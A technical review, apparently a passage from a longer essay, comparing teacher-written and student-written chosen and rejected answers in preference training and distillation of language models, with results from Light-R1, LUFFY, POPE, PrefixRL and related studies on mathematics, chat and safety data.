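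The closest comparison so far is the chat experiment in SODA, where using a student's own answers as the rejected ones gave about three times the gain of using another student's. The two students were of similar size, so the experiment did not test rejected answers from a much weaker model. Ettinger and colleagues compared their pairs with further SFT, and Lee and colleagues compared theirs with pairs written by R1. A direct test would keep Olmo's mathematics prompts and Qwen3-32B's correct answers, and replace only Qwen3-0.6B's wrong answers with the student's own.

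Even if the student's own mistakes worked better, they would take more work to collect. The same two Qwen models supplied pairs for students with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, while a student's own mistakes have to be sampled again for each new model. Identifying them also requires a verifier or a judge, and most of Olmo's 200,000 prompts are not mathematics problems with a known answer.

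## Experiments in which the student's own correct answers did better

Light-R1's developers took their chosen answers from DeepSeek-R1 because, they say, a stronger model's answers worked better on hard mathematics. Several other groups found that students learned more from their own good answers. Those results contradict Light-R1's claim only if the students were learning problems they could rarely solve, so comparing the findings requires knowing how hard each study's problems were for its student.

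### The student's solutions to GPT-4's problems

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence from mathematics in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on the solutions. They then sampled 100 attempts per problem from this student and kept up to four varied correct ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-Math-7B on the student's solutions instead of the teachers'.

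The student's solutions gave the better model at every data size. Matching it with the teachers' solutions alone took about twice as many problems.

The error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of teacher-solved problems. Doubling $D$ therefore multiplies the error rate by about 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.97 on MATH, so a model that fails on 50% of MATH problems would still fail on about 48%.

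When Setlur and colleagues allowed only one student solution per problem and kept the problems the same, the student's solutions still did better by more than 1 point, so seeing several solutions to each problem could explain only some of the gain. They argue that the student's solutions are easier to fit. The original model already gave them a higher probability than the teachers' solutions, and earlier research suggests that models tend to memorise unlikely text during fine-tuning instead of learning something that carries over to new problems. The *Index SLM Technical Report* gives a similar reason for the harm done by its human-written refusals, which were very unlikely under the model.

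The student could solve these problems with enough attempts. Over 100 attempts, a student with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 99% chance of at least one success, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 has a 63% chance. The student had also trained on the teachers' solutions to the same problems before attempting them, so many of its correct solutions may restate theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for having a student rewrite its teacher's solutions than for doing without a teacher. The experiment also used only SFT, with no preference pairs.

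Student-written solutions have a weakness too, because checking the final answer doesn't catch bad steps that lead nowhere. In one problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and her relatives give her $45. The student's solution contains a wrong step, that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but never uses that figure and ends with the correct answer, $5. Adding more student solutions to the same problems eventually stopped improving the model, and on GSM8K it could make the model worse. To test whether bad steps were the cause, Setlur and colleagues inserted some into the student's correct solutions. Training on these altered solutions produced a worse model than training on the teachers' solutions.

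### Finding the step that went wrong

Setlur and colleagues next used the student's failed attempts as rejected answers. Ordinary DPO on the full attempts did not improve on SFT, even after they tuned $\beta$. DPO helped when they cut off each attempt at the step that caused it to fail.

To find that step, they had the student continue from every point in the failed attempt and estimated its chance $Q_i$ of still reaching the correct answer after step $i$. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to that chance:

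$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$$

A point counted as successful if at least one of five continuations reached the answer. If a single continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the point counts as successful with probability $Q=1-(1-q)^5$.

In the counting example, the student's pass rate was 0.25, which gives $Q=0.76$. Listing 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6 should leave $Q$ about the same. Suppose that after the student writes "4 × 6 = 24", only one continuation in fifty reaches the correct answer. Then $Q$ falls to 0.10, and the step has an advantage of −0.66. The rejected answer ends at that step, so training does not also lower the probability of the correct subtraction that follows.

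Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A_i/\beta}$, where $A_i$ is the step's advantage. The proof assumes that the two answers in each pair share every step up to the critical one and that the advantages determine which answer is chosen. Their main experiments used a looser version of this setup, in which the chosen answer was a complete correct solution.

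This version worked as well as SFT on eight times as many teacher-solved problems. By the same power laws, that cuts the error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. It is unclear how much this supports student-written chosen answers, because the paper's algorithm draws them from both the teachers' and the student's solutions, while its appendix mentions only the student's. The evidence about rejected answers is stronger, since locating a mistake in them turned no gain into a large one.

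The benefit may also depend on stopping SFT early. In a toy task, a small GPT-2 model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where only the first move from the centre is hard to predict. Step-level DPO sharply reduced the test error if SFT had stopped early, but had no effect if SFT had continued until the model memorised its training examples. Light-R1's student had gone through its hard examples eight times, so it may have had less to gain from training on its mistakes.

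### Phi-4-Mini and its "rollouts"

In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025; not the Xu and Peng who developed REDI) trained Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model of that name on rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, partly obtained through public data sets. They call the preference stage "Rollout DPO", which can suggest that the student wrote the answers, because a rollout usually means an attempt by the model in training. R1's correct solutions went into SFT, and its wrong ones became the rejected answers. An earlier experimental version used 300,000 pairs of the same kind, and the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) says only that "larger reasoning models" wrote the data.

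| Stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 71.8 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| SFT on all R1 traces | 82.9 | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| SFT on a selected subset | 89.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| Rollout DPO | 93.6 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.6 | 57.5 | 52.0 |

The 6.7-point gain on AIME amounts to two problems, averaged over only three runs, so chance may account for some of it. The 4.3-point gain on MATH-500 is more reliable. The result may be good partly because GPT-4o-mini rechecked solutions the verifier had marked wrong, which should have kept many correct solutions out of the rejected answers. Xu and colleagues give no score for further SFT on the chosen answers, so the table doesn't separate the effect of R1's mistakes from the effect of more imitation.

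These pairs are of the same kind as those in REDI and DeepDistill. Each required a correct and an incorrect answer from R1 to the same problem. That does not show whether the student could solve the problem, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Light-R1's claim.

Another experiment with Phi-4-Mini does support the idea that some text is too hard for a student to fit. Training it directly on small sets of carefully selected reasoning traces cut its MATH-500 score from 71.8 to 57.8 with LIMO and to 47.0 with S1K. Training on a far larger collection of R1 traces raised the score. A small student may need a large number of teacher-written traces before it benefits from them.

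### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

The largest advantage for student-written pairs appears in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the same SFT, half of it on safety data, and then ran DPO on several sets of pairs built from the same 10,000 safety prompts. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies rated 5, the most harmful.

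| Student | GPT-4o's answer over the student's | Best over worst from 11 models | Best over worst from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 29 |

Every student complied with harmful requests far more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than after training on its own. The differences range from 29 to 49 points, too large to be due to chance even with only 100 requests.

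However, the first and last columns differ both in who wrote the answers and in how the answers were labelled, two factors that *DCRM* (2025) separates in its classification of preference data. In the first column, GPT-4o's answer was always the chosen one. In the other two, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The average falls from 54% in the first column to 22% in the second, even though GPT-4o is one of the 11 models used there, and to 14% in the third. Most of the harm therefore came from always preferring one author's answers without checking them.

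The remaining 8 points are also uncertain, because on a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases, the pairs from 11 models did at least as well as the student's own pairs for all six students. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, since a reply can be safe without such a phrase.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to how easily the chosen and rejected answers can be told apart. They trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the two. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, while its scores for the student's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped. DPO's loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps, long before the student could have learned much about safety. Across all the students and data sets, the safest models came from pairs whose answers were moderately hard to tell apart. When the two answers were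 too similar, the pairs probably carried too little information about safety.

In DPO, a difference in style between the two answers can slow the learning of a difference in substance. The margin between their implicit rewards can be written as $s + c$, where $s$ comes from style and $c$ from substance. Both parts grow at a rate proportional to the same weight, $\sigma(-(s+c))$, which starts at 0.5. If the student quickly learns to recognise GPT-4o's style, and $s$ reaches 5 while $c$ is still zero, the weight falls to 0.007. The student then learns substance from that pair at about one seventy-fifth of the initial rate. When the student writes both answers, $s$ stays small, so the weight stays high until the student learns some other difference between them.

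Which surface features matter is less clear. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible causes of harm from a set that paired human-chosen answers with the student's, where the rate of harmful replies was 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. None of these features explains the harm, so the evidence for the surface-feature account is indirect.

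Curci and colleagues found that formatting accounted for most of the stylistic differences between two models' answers to GSM8K maths problems. They point out that if a prompt asks for the answer after a row of hash signs, both answers in a good pair should include them. Otherwise the student can lower its loss by learning the format.

Even when the chosen and rejected answers don't differ in style, the student may learn little about correctness from them. Lee and colleagues took both answers from one model, and the student scored 57.3 overall when trained to prefer correct answers and 56.6 when trained to prefer wrong ones. That model was smaller than the student, so the student's own answers might have given a clearer result.

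*More is Less* provides little evidence against Light-R1's claim about hard problems. A model with 7 billion parameters can decline a harmful request, so it doesn't need GPT-4o to supply an answer it couldn't write itself. On five tests of knowledge and common sense, the source of the pairs changed the average score by at most 2 points.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, avoided one of these problems by labelling every pair with the same reward model. Their students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT. One set of pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat prompts with answers by 17 models, and the other paired the student's own answers to the same prompts.

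Li and Khashabi compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a student's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's. Compared with training on the other models' pairs, training Llama on its own pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on programming, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. They conclude that training on a student's own answers works better for tasks with a checkable answer.

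That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Nobody checked the mathematical answers, and the test has only 805 prompts in 16 categories, about 50 per category on average, so differences of this size could be due to chance. UltraFeedback's 17 models include GPT-4, but also models much weaker at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B, such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, so this comparison differs from one between a student and DeepSeek-R1. The student's own answers may have been better for mathematics simply because many of the others were poor.

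The case for a mixture is stronger. The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates and average scores on eight other tests. Each run used the same number of pairs.

| Pairs | Tülu, AlpacaEval | Tülu, eight tests | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 59.7 | 24.4 | 60.9 |
| Other models' | 14.2 | 60.0 | 27.9 | 61.7 |
| Student's own | 15.2 | 59.7 | 27.3 | 62.1 |
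| Half of each | 20.6 | 61.1 | 29.4 | 63.1 |

Neither source alone was clearly better, but the mixture did best in all four comparisons. The mixture also beat both single sources for both students on a second preference data set. Orca-Math had likewise scored higher with correct answers from both the teacher and the student than with the teacher's alone.

The other models' answers seem to add a kind of variety that the student can't easily produce. Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own answers more varied by sampling more randomly or by asking for a different answer each time. Win rates were between 21.4 and 26.9, below the mixture's 29.4, because the more varied answers were also worse. Keeping only the best 40% of the other models' pairs improved the mixture further.

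The prompts were mostly ordinary chat requests that an 8-billion-parameter model can handle. The reward model also picks a best answer even if all the candidates are wrong, so if the student failed every attempt at a hard mathematics problem, the method would still produce a pair with no correct solution in it.

### Students whose own answers were not good enough

Even in chat, a student's own answers are not always the better choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, repeated the comparison with weaker students, again using UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval. They also used a preference model to compare each student's answers with the other models' answers to the same prompts.

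| Student | Comparisons won by its answers | Win rate before | After training on other models' pairs | After training on its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 40% | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The student's own pairs were better only for Llama, whose answers usually beat the other models'. For Qwen and Phi-2, they did harm.

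The better source of pairs can change during training, as it did for Zephyr. After one round on the other models' pairs, its answers won 66% of the comparisons. A second round on the same kind of pairs raised its win rate only from 20.8% to 23.8%, while a second round on its own new answers raised it to 33.3%. Training on its own pairs first and the other models' pairs second gave 22.2%.

Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages, an early one in which the student needs varied examples of good answers and a later one in which it needs high-quality answers close to the best it can write. To separate this from the effect of authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first stage, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. In the second, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 and UltraFeedback's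 added 3.0. Zephyr wrote neither set, so training on its own answers can't explain the reversal. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also puts more weight on the quality of the chosen answer than on its source.

One proposed test is to have the preference model compare answers from the two sources before training, then use the source that wins more often. This predicted the better source in most cases. In one exception, Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons after a round of training on its own pairs, but training on the other models' pairs still improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own.

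On mathematics problems with verified answers, the student's correct answers and the teacher's have to be compared problem by problem, because the student's pass rate varies. At a pass rate of 0.5, the student produces correct answers about as often as wrong ones. At a pass rate of 0.001, it would fail to produce a correct answer in 100 attempts about nine times out of ten.

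## Hard problems: when the student has no correct answer of its own

A student with a pass rate of $p$ fails all $n$ attempts at a problem with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 16 attempts, this probability is 0.3% at a pass rate of 30% and 72% at a pass rate of 2%. When every attempt fails, a developer who wants the student to write both the chosen and the rejected answer has no pair to train on. A teacher that solves the same problem half the time would almost certainly produce a correct answer within 16 attempts.

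More sampling can make up for a low pass rate, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly as the pass rate falls. A 90% chance of at least one correct answer takes 7 attempts at a pass rate of 30%, 114 at 2% and about 2,300 at 0.1%. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, 114 attempts use over a million tokens for a single chosen answer.

The student's mistakes can't fill the gap, because they add very little at such low pass rates, as the first-step calculation for Light-R1 showed. Zhao and colleagues call training that makes hard-to-reach answers reachable "support expansion", and class most offline preference training as reshaping what a model can already do. Pairing a teacher's solution with a failed attempt at an unsolved problem is therefore an attempt at support expansion with a loss better suited to reshaping.

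### How hard problems drop out of the training set

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems, half with a pass rate of 2% and half with 30%, and samples the student 16 times on each. About 138 of the hard problems and 498 of the easier ones yield at least one correct answer, so the hard problems' share of the set falls from 50% to 22%. If the developer keeps every correct answer instead of one per problem, the hard problems supply 160 of the 2,560 answers, or 6%.

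Such problems are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, given 32 attempts per problem, solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training collection. Some attempts may have failed only because they hit the 16,000-token limit. Many reinforcement-learning recipes deliberately discard unsolved problems, because a problem produces no training signal when every attempt fails.

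Qu and colleagues also measured the effect of shifting the training mix towards easier problems. They collected 256 problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train it on these problems alone or together with easier ones.

| Training problems | Pass rate on the hard problems | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.6 | 48.1 |
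| 256 hard | 13.6 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easier | 2.2 | 61.9 |

Adding easier problems raised the AIME score but erased most of the student's progress on the hard ones. Dilution may explain part of the loss, since hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest set. Qu and colleagues attribute it mainly to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward rather than on the rest. A training set without its hard problems can therefore still produce a good AIME score, so AIME may be a poor test of whether a teacher's solutions to those problems help.

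The student can sometimes solve problems with a measured pass rate of zero. It had failed each of these problems 128 times, yet the first row shows that 0.6% of its fresh samples were correct. A problem with that pass rate yields no success in 128 attempts about half the time, so many problems that seem unsolvable are ones the student solves rarely. Ordinary reinforcement learning found enough of these rare successes to reach 13.6% without a teacher.

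Wen and colleagues give no pass rates for the problems in Light-R1's preference pairs, so it is hard to say how many were like these. They report that in preliminary experiments, about 20% of the training data still had a pass rate below 50% after a single SFT stage, so the student usually solved the other 80%. To choose the 3,000 problems for the second round, they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model the same size as the student. They kept problems on which this model's pass rate fell below an unstated threshold and which DeepSeek-R1 solved only some of the time.

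### Lucky answers and wrong labels

When the student does solve a hard problem, its solution is less trustworthy, because the verifier also passes right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and these make up a larger share of the correct answers on hard problems. Suppose faulty reasoning still reaches the right number 1% of the time. If the student reasons correctly in 30% of its attempts, about 2% of its correct answers come from faulty reasoning. If it reasons correctly in only 1% of them, its pass rate is about 2%, and about half of its correct answers come from faulty reasoning.

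The listed answers are also less reliable on hard problems. Wen and colleagues found this when selecting problems for reinforcement learning from Big-Math, a large public collection. They estimated each problem's pass rate with their 7-billion-parameter model and kept only problems with rates between 0.25 and 0.625. They also checked some problems with a pass rate of zero by hand, though they don't say how many. Over half of these had a wrong listed answer or one that their rule-based checker could not verify, such as a piece of text or a complicated conditional expression. They then used a language model as a second verifier to find the problems that were really difficult.

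Even a data set with mostly correct labels can produce a figure that high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have faulty labels, and the student never solves 5% of the other 950. It then has a pass rate of zero on about 98 problems, and just over half of those are faulty. That share grows as the student improves. If it fails only 2% of the sound problems, faulty ones make up 72% of those with a pass rate of zero.

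Light-R1's recipe gives some protection against wrong labels because it verifies the teacher's answer. If the listed answer is wrong, a correct solution by R1 also fails the check and the problem is dropped. But if the teacher makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the label, the pair trains the student away from an attempt that may have been right. Sampling the teacher many times until one solution passes makes this more likely. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) lacks this protection because it accepts the reference solution without checking it when every student attempt fails, which is when the label is most suspect.

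### Traces that a small student can't use

A correct solution may still be a bad target if the student can't learn to write anything like it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on each of two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. One set contained long reasoning traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other contained short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

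| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces were worse for the three smallest students and better for the three largest, and the same pattern held for four Llama students. Differences of a point or two mean little, because two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems and each student answered once, but the gaps at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters are too large to dismiss. Whether the teacher was a large or a small chat model mattered less. The 7B student scored 6.6 points higher with solutions by Qwen2.5-72B than with those by Qwen2.5-3B, while the 0.5B student scored 3.5 points lower.

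The student's earlier training matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues found a smaller gap for students already specialised in mathematics, which may explain why REDI's 1.5-billion-parameter student, built on a mathematics model, did well on R1's traces. By contrast, *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* reports that two general chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, scored below their starting averages at every checkpoint during ten passes of SFT on Light-R1's 76,000 traces. The 7B model exceeded its starting average from the fifth pass onwards.

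The 3B student scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short solutions, better than with either alone. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were words such as "wait" and "but". Much of what a small student learns from long traces may therefore be the manner of reasoning without the ability to use it.

All of this concerns SFT on problems that were not chosen for being hard. It probably understates the difficulty for pairs on problems the student has not solved, where the teacher's reasoning is likely to be longer and less familiar to the student.

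### Pairs that are hard to rank

The closest evidence on difficulty from DPO concerns chat. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference set in half, trained a model on one half, and measured its DPO loss on the other. A pair counts as difficult if the trained model fails to prefer the chosen answer. Across four students of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the difficult pairs in training lowered the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by 9.4%, as judged by a reward model.

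Bad labels don't seem to be the cause, since swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. Larger students could use more of the data. A student with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%.

I would not carry this result over to hard mathematics problems without a test, and the reason lies in the definition.

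Gao and colleagues measure how hard it is to rank two answers rather than the difficulty of the problem itself. R1's solution and a student's failed attempt usually differ so much in style that a trained model could rank them easily, even if the student never solves the problem.

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* comes close to the opposite advice. Its method, SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), scores pairs under the current student during training and skips those with low scores. With $L$ for the total length of the two answers and $\epsilon$ for a small constant, the score is

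$$s=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{y\in\{y^{+},\,y^{-}\}}\frac{(1-p_y)^2}{p_y(1-p_y)+\epsilon},\qquad p_{y^{+}}=\sigma(r_w),\quad p_{y^{-}}=\sigma(-r_l)$$

The numerator is the square of the loss's gradient, which measures how much the student has to correct. The denominator is the loss's curvature, which is meant to penalise pairs that make training unstable. The paper's term for the highest-scoring pairs is "stable confident errors".

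Without $\epsilon$, the score simplifies to $(e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l})/L$. It is high when the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model, or the rejected one more likely. In the displaced state from the section on NCA, with $r_w=-3$ and $r_l=-9$, the numerator is about 20, compared with 2 at the start of training. SAGE therefore concentrates its updates on displaced pairs, which is sensible, but the curvature explanation is doubtful. Each term rises whenever that answer's loss rises, so dividing by curvature changes only the relative weights of the two answers and their length.

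The training pairs came from Light-R1's cleaned set of 1,659, plus 2,475 new pairs containing mistakes by DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, so none of the students wrote its own rejected answers. Early in training, the method draws 90% of its candidates from pairs that a judge model found easy to tell apart. By the end, it draws 40% from these pairs and trains on only the top-scoring 40% of candidates. The averages cover eight mathematics tests.

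| Student | Before | NCA on all pairs | NCA with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 55.1 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

Five repeated runs of the smallest student gave 37.3 with SAGE and 36.1 without it, so that gain is probably real. About 1.8 of the 7B student's 2.4-point lead comes from AIME and AMC, which together have 70 problems.

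SAGE does not identify problems that the student can't solve. Both implicit rewards start at zero whatever the pass rate, so at first the score depends only on length and favours the shortest pairs. Since hard problems tend to need longer solutions, dividing by $L$ may even disfavour them.

### LUFFY: one teacher trace among the student's attempts

Reinforcement learning provides more direct tests on problems the student has not solved. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem.

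*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) introduces LUFFY, which replaces one of the student's eight answers with a correct trace by DeepSeek-R1. If the student's seven remaining attempts all fail, the average reward is 1/8, so R1's trace gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. This is much the same contrast as in a Light-R1 pair. If six of the seven succeed, R1's trace gets only 0.125, the same as each of the student's correct answers. The teacher's influence therefore shrinks as the student's pass rate rises, without anyone having to set a threshold.

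A second change deals with tokens that the student finds unlikely. The basic version of the method weights each of R1's tokens by the student's probability $\pi$ for it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with 0.01. The student then mostly reinforces what it already does. LUFFY changes the weight to

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

which is 0.09 for the likely token and 0.08 for the unlikely one. SFT would give both a weight of 1.

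The main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 45,000 problems. The columns give averages over six mathematics tests and over three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
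| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Three of these runs used R1's traces and did worse than LUFFY in mathematics, one of them by 10 points. The benefit of a correct teacher solution evidently depends a great deal on how it is used in training.

One experiment compared LUFFY with ordinary reinforcement learning on a weaker student, Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on problems that R1 solved within 2,000 tokens. When the training set included problems with solutions of up to 4,000 tokens, the training reward for ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed to zero, while LUFFY's kept rising. This supports the idea that a teacher helps when the student can't solve problems on its own. But the length of R1's solution is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the experiment didn't include pass rates for problems that the student had never solved.

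### Giving the student only the start of a solution

Later methods give the student part of a correct solution and let it write the rest. In POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), the developer finds the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the student solve the problem at least once. The developer then trains the student with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The student trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text.

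On the 256 hard problems, Qu and colleagues compared this with two kinds of SFT. Success within 16 attempts measures how many problems the student can solve at all.

| Training | Pass rate on the hard problems | Solved within 16 attempts | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT on human openings with the student's correct continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
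| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |

After SFT on full, correct solutions to these very problems, the student still solved them only 2% of the time, and its AIME score fell by 14 points. Human solutions are a harsher test than R1's traces because they usually leave out the search that led to the answer, but the result is still a reason for concern about using textbook solutions as chosen answers. Qu and colleagues also could not get LUFFY to train stably on the same human solutions.

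POPE improves on ordinary reinforcement learning slightly in pass rate and more in the number of problems solved. It is also less affected by the addition of easier problems. With 1,000 of them added, the pass rate on the hard set was 14.0% with openings and 2.2% without.

Transfer to the full problem seems to depend on the student revisiting the opening steps it was given. When Qu and colleagues told the student not to repeat or paraphrase those steps, it did better when given them and worse without them.

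Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested a similar method, PrefixRL, on 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B student had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The student had already had SFT on long reasoning traces. They sampled it until it solved each problem once, then kept three openings of that solution, cut at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Training on the problems with these openings raised accuracy on the original problems to more than three times that of the best alternative, SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The student's AIME 2025 score rose from 38.2 to 61.3.

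They also took the openings from Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, and these worked about as well. This is the closest thing to a comparison of who wrote the solutions on hard problems, and it shows no advantage for either model. But the solutions served as starting points here. Who wrote them could matter more when they are training targets, because the student then has to learn to write the text itself.

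*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the same principle with a 27-billion-parameter teacher and puts the teacher's help in the student's prompt instead of the loss.

### Correcting a failed attempt

None of these experiments used preference pairs, but *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) did, on problems where all 16 of the student's attempts had failed. The students were Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming, science and tool use. A stronger model edits a failed attempt as little as possible until a verifier accepts it, and the edited version becomes the chosen answer. The DPO loss then counts only the tokens that differ. In the counting example, it would count only "24" and "12" and the arithmetic that follows from them.

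They judged each method by its accuracy on both the hard problems and held-out problems from the same benchmark. On a combined measure of the two, their method did best in eight of nine comparisons with GRPO and distillation from token probabilities, and in seven of nine with Lin and Han's method and SODA.

When the chosen answers were standard solutions written without reference to the student's attempt, instead of small corrections to it, the score on held-out problems fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Larger edits did steadily more damage. The paper's theory suggests a possible reason. Its bound on the student's loss of performance is proportional to $mH$, where $m$ is the size of the edit and $H$ is the maximum length of an answer. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, replacing all of it instead of 20 tokens makes the bound 500 times as large. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual damage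 may be far smaller.

This is evidence that a full solution from outside makes the student lose some of its existing ability, but not that the solution fails to teach the hard problem. The problems were also less difficult than POPE's or PrefixRL's, since a student with a 10% pass rate on a problem would still fail all 16 attempts 19% of the time.

### When a teacher's answer should help

The case for teacher-written chosen answers is strongest when the student's pass rate is below about 4%, the rate at which 16 attempts have an even chance of containing no correct answer. Above that, correct solutions from the student are easy to sample, and in most of the comparisons on tasks within a student's reach, training on them or on a mixture of student and teacher solutions worked better. The threshold falls as the sampling budget grows, to about 0.5% at 128 attempts.

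The listed answer also has to be right. For problems with a pass rate of zero, Wen and colleagues' check suggests treating the listed answer as doubtful until a second verifier or several agreeing teacher solutions confirm it.

The student must be able to learn from the teacher's text. Given Li and colleagues' results, long traces are a poor choice for general chat models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Tiwari and colleagues found that DPO did worse than SFT when the student gave the chosen answers very low probability. Running SFT on the teacher's traces first reduces this problem if the student is large enough to benefit. Light-R1's student was large enough and had already been trained with SFT on the teacher's traces.

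When a failed attempt can be repaired, Deshmukh and colleagues' results favour correcting it over writing a fresh solution. If the student's whole approach was wrong, a fresh solution may be the only option. It then matters more to use a loss such as NCA, which keeps that solution's likelihood from falling, because likelihood displacement should do the most harm on problems the student never solves.

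Researchers could test Wen and colleagues' claim directly with sampling like PrefixRL's. They would take the model from Light-R1's second SFT round and find problems that it fails in all 16 attempts but solves at least once in 1,000. At a pass rate of 0.5%, 1,000 attempts contain a correct answer more than 99% of the time. A judge would remove solutions that are right by luck. The researchers would then train one copy of the student with R1's solutions as the chosen answers and another with the student's own correct solutions, keeping everything else the same.

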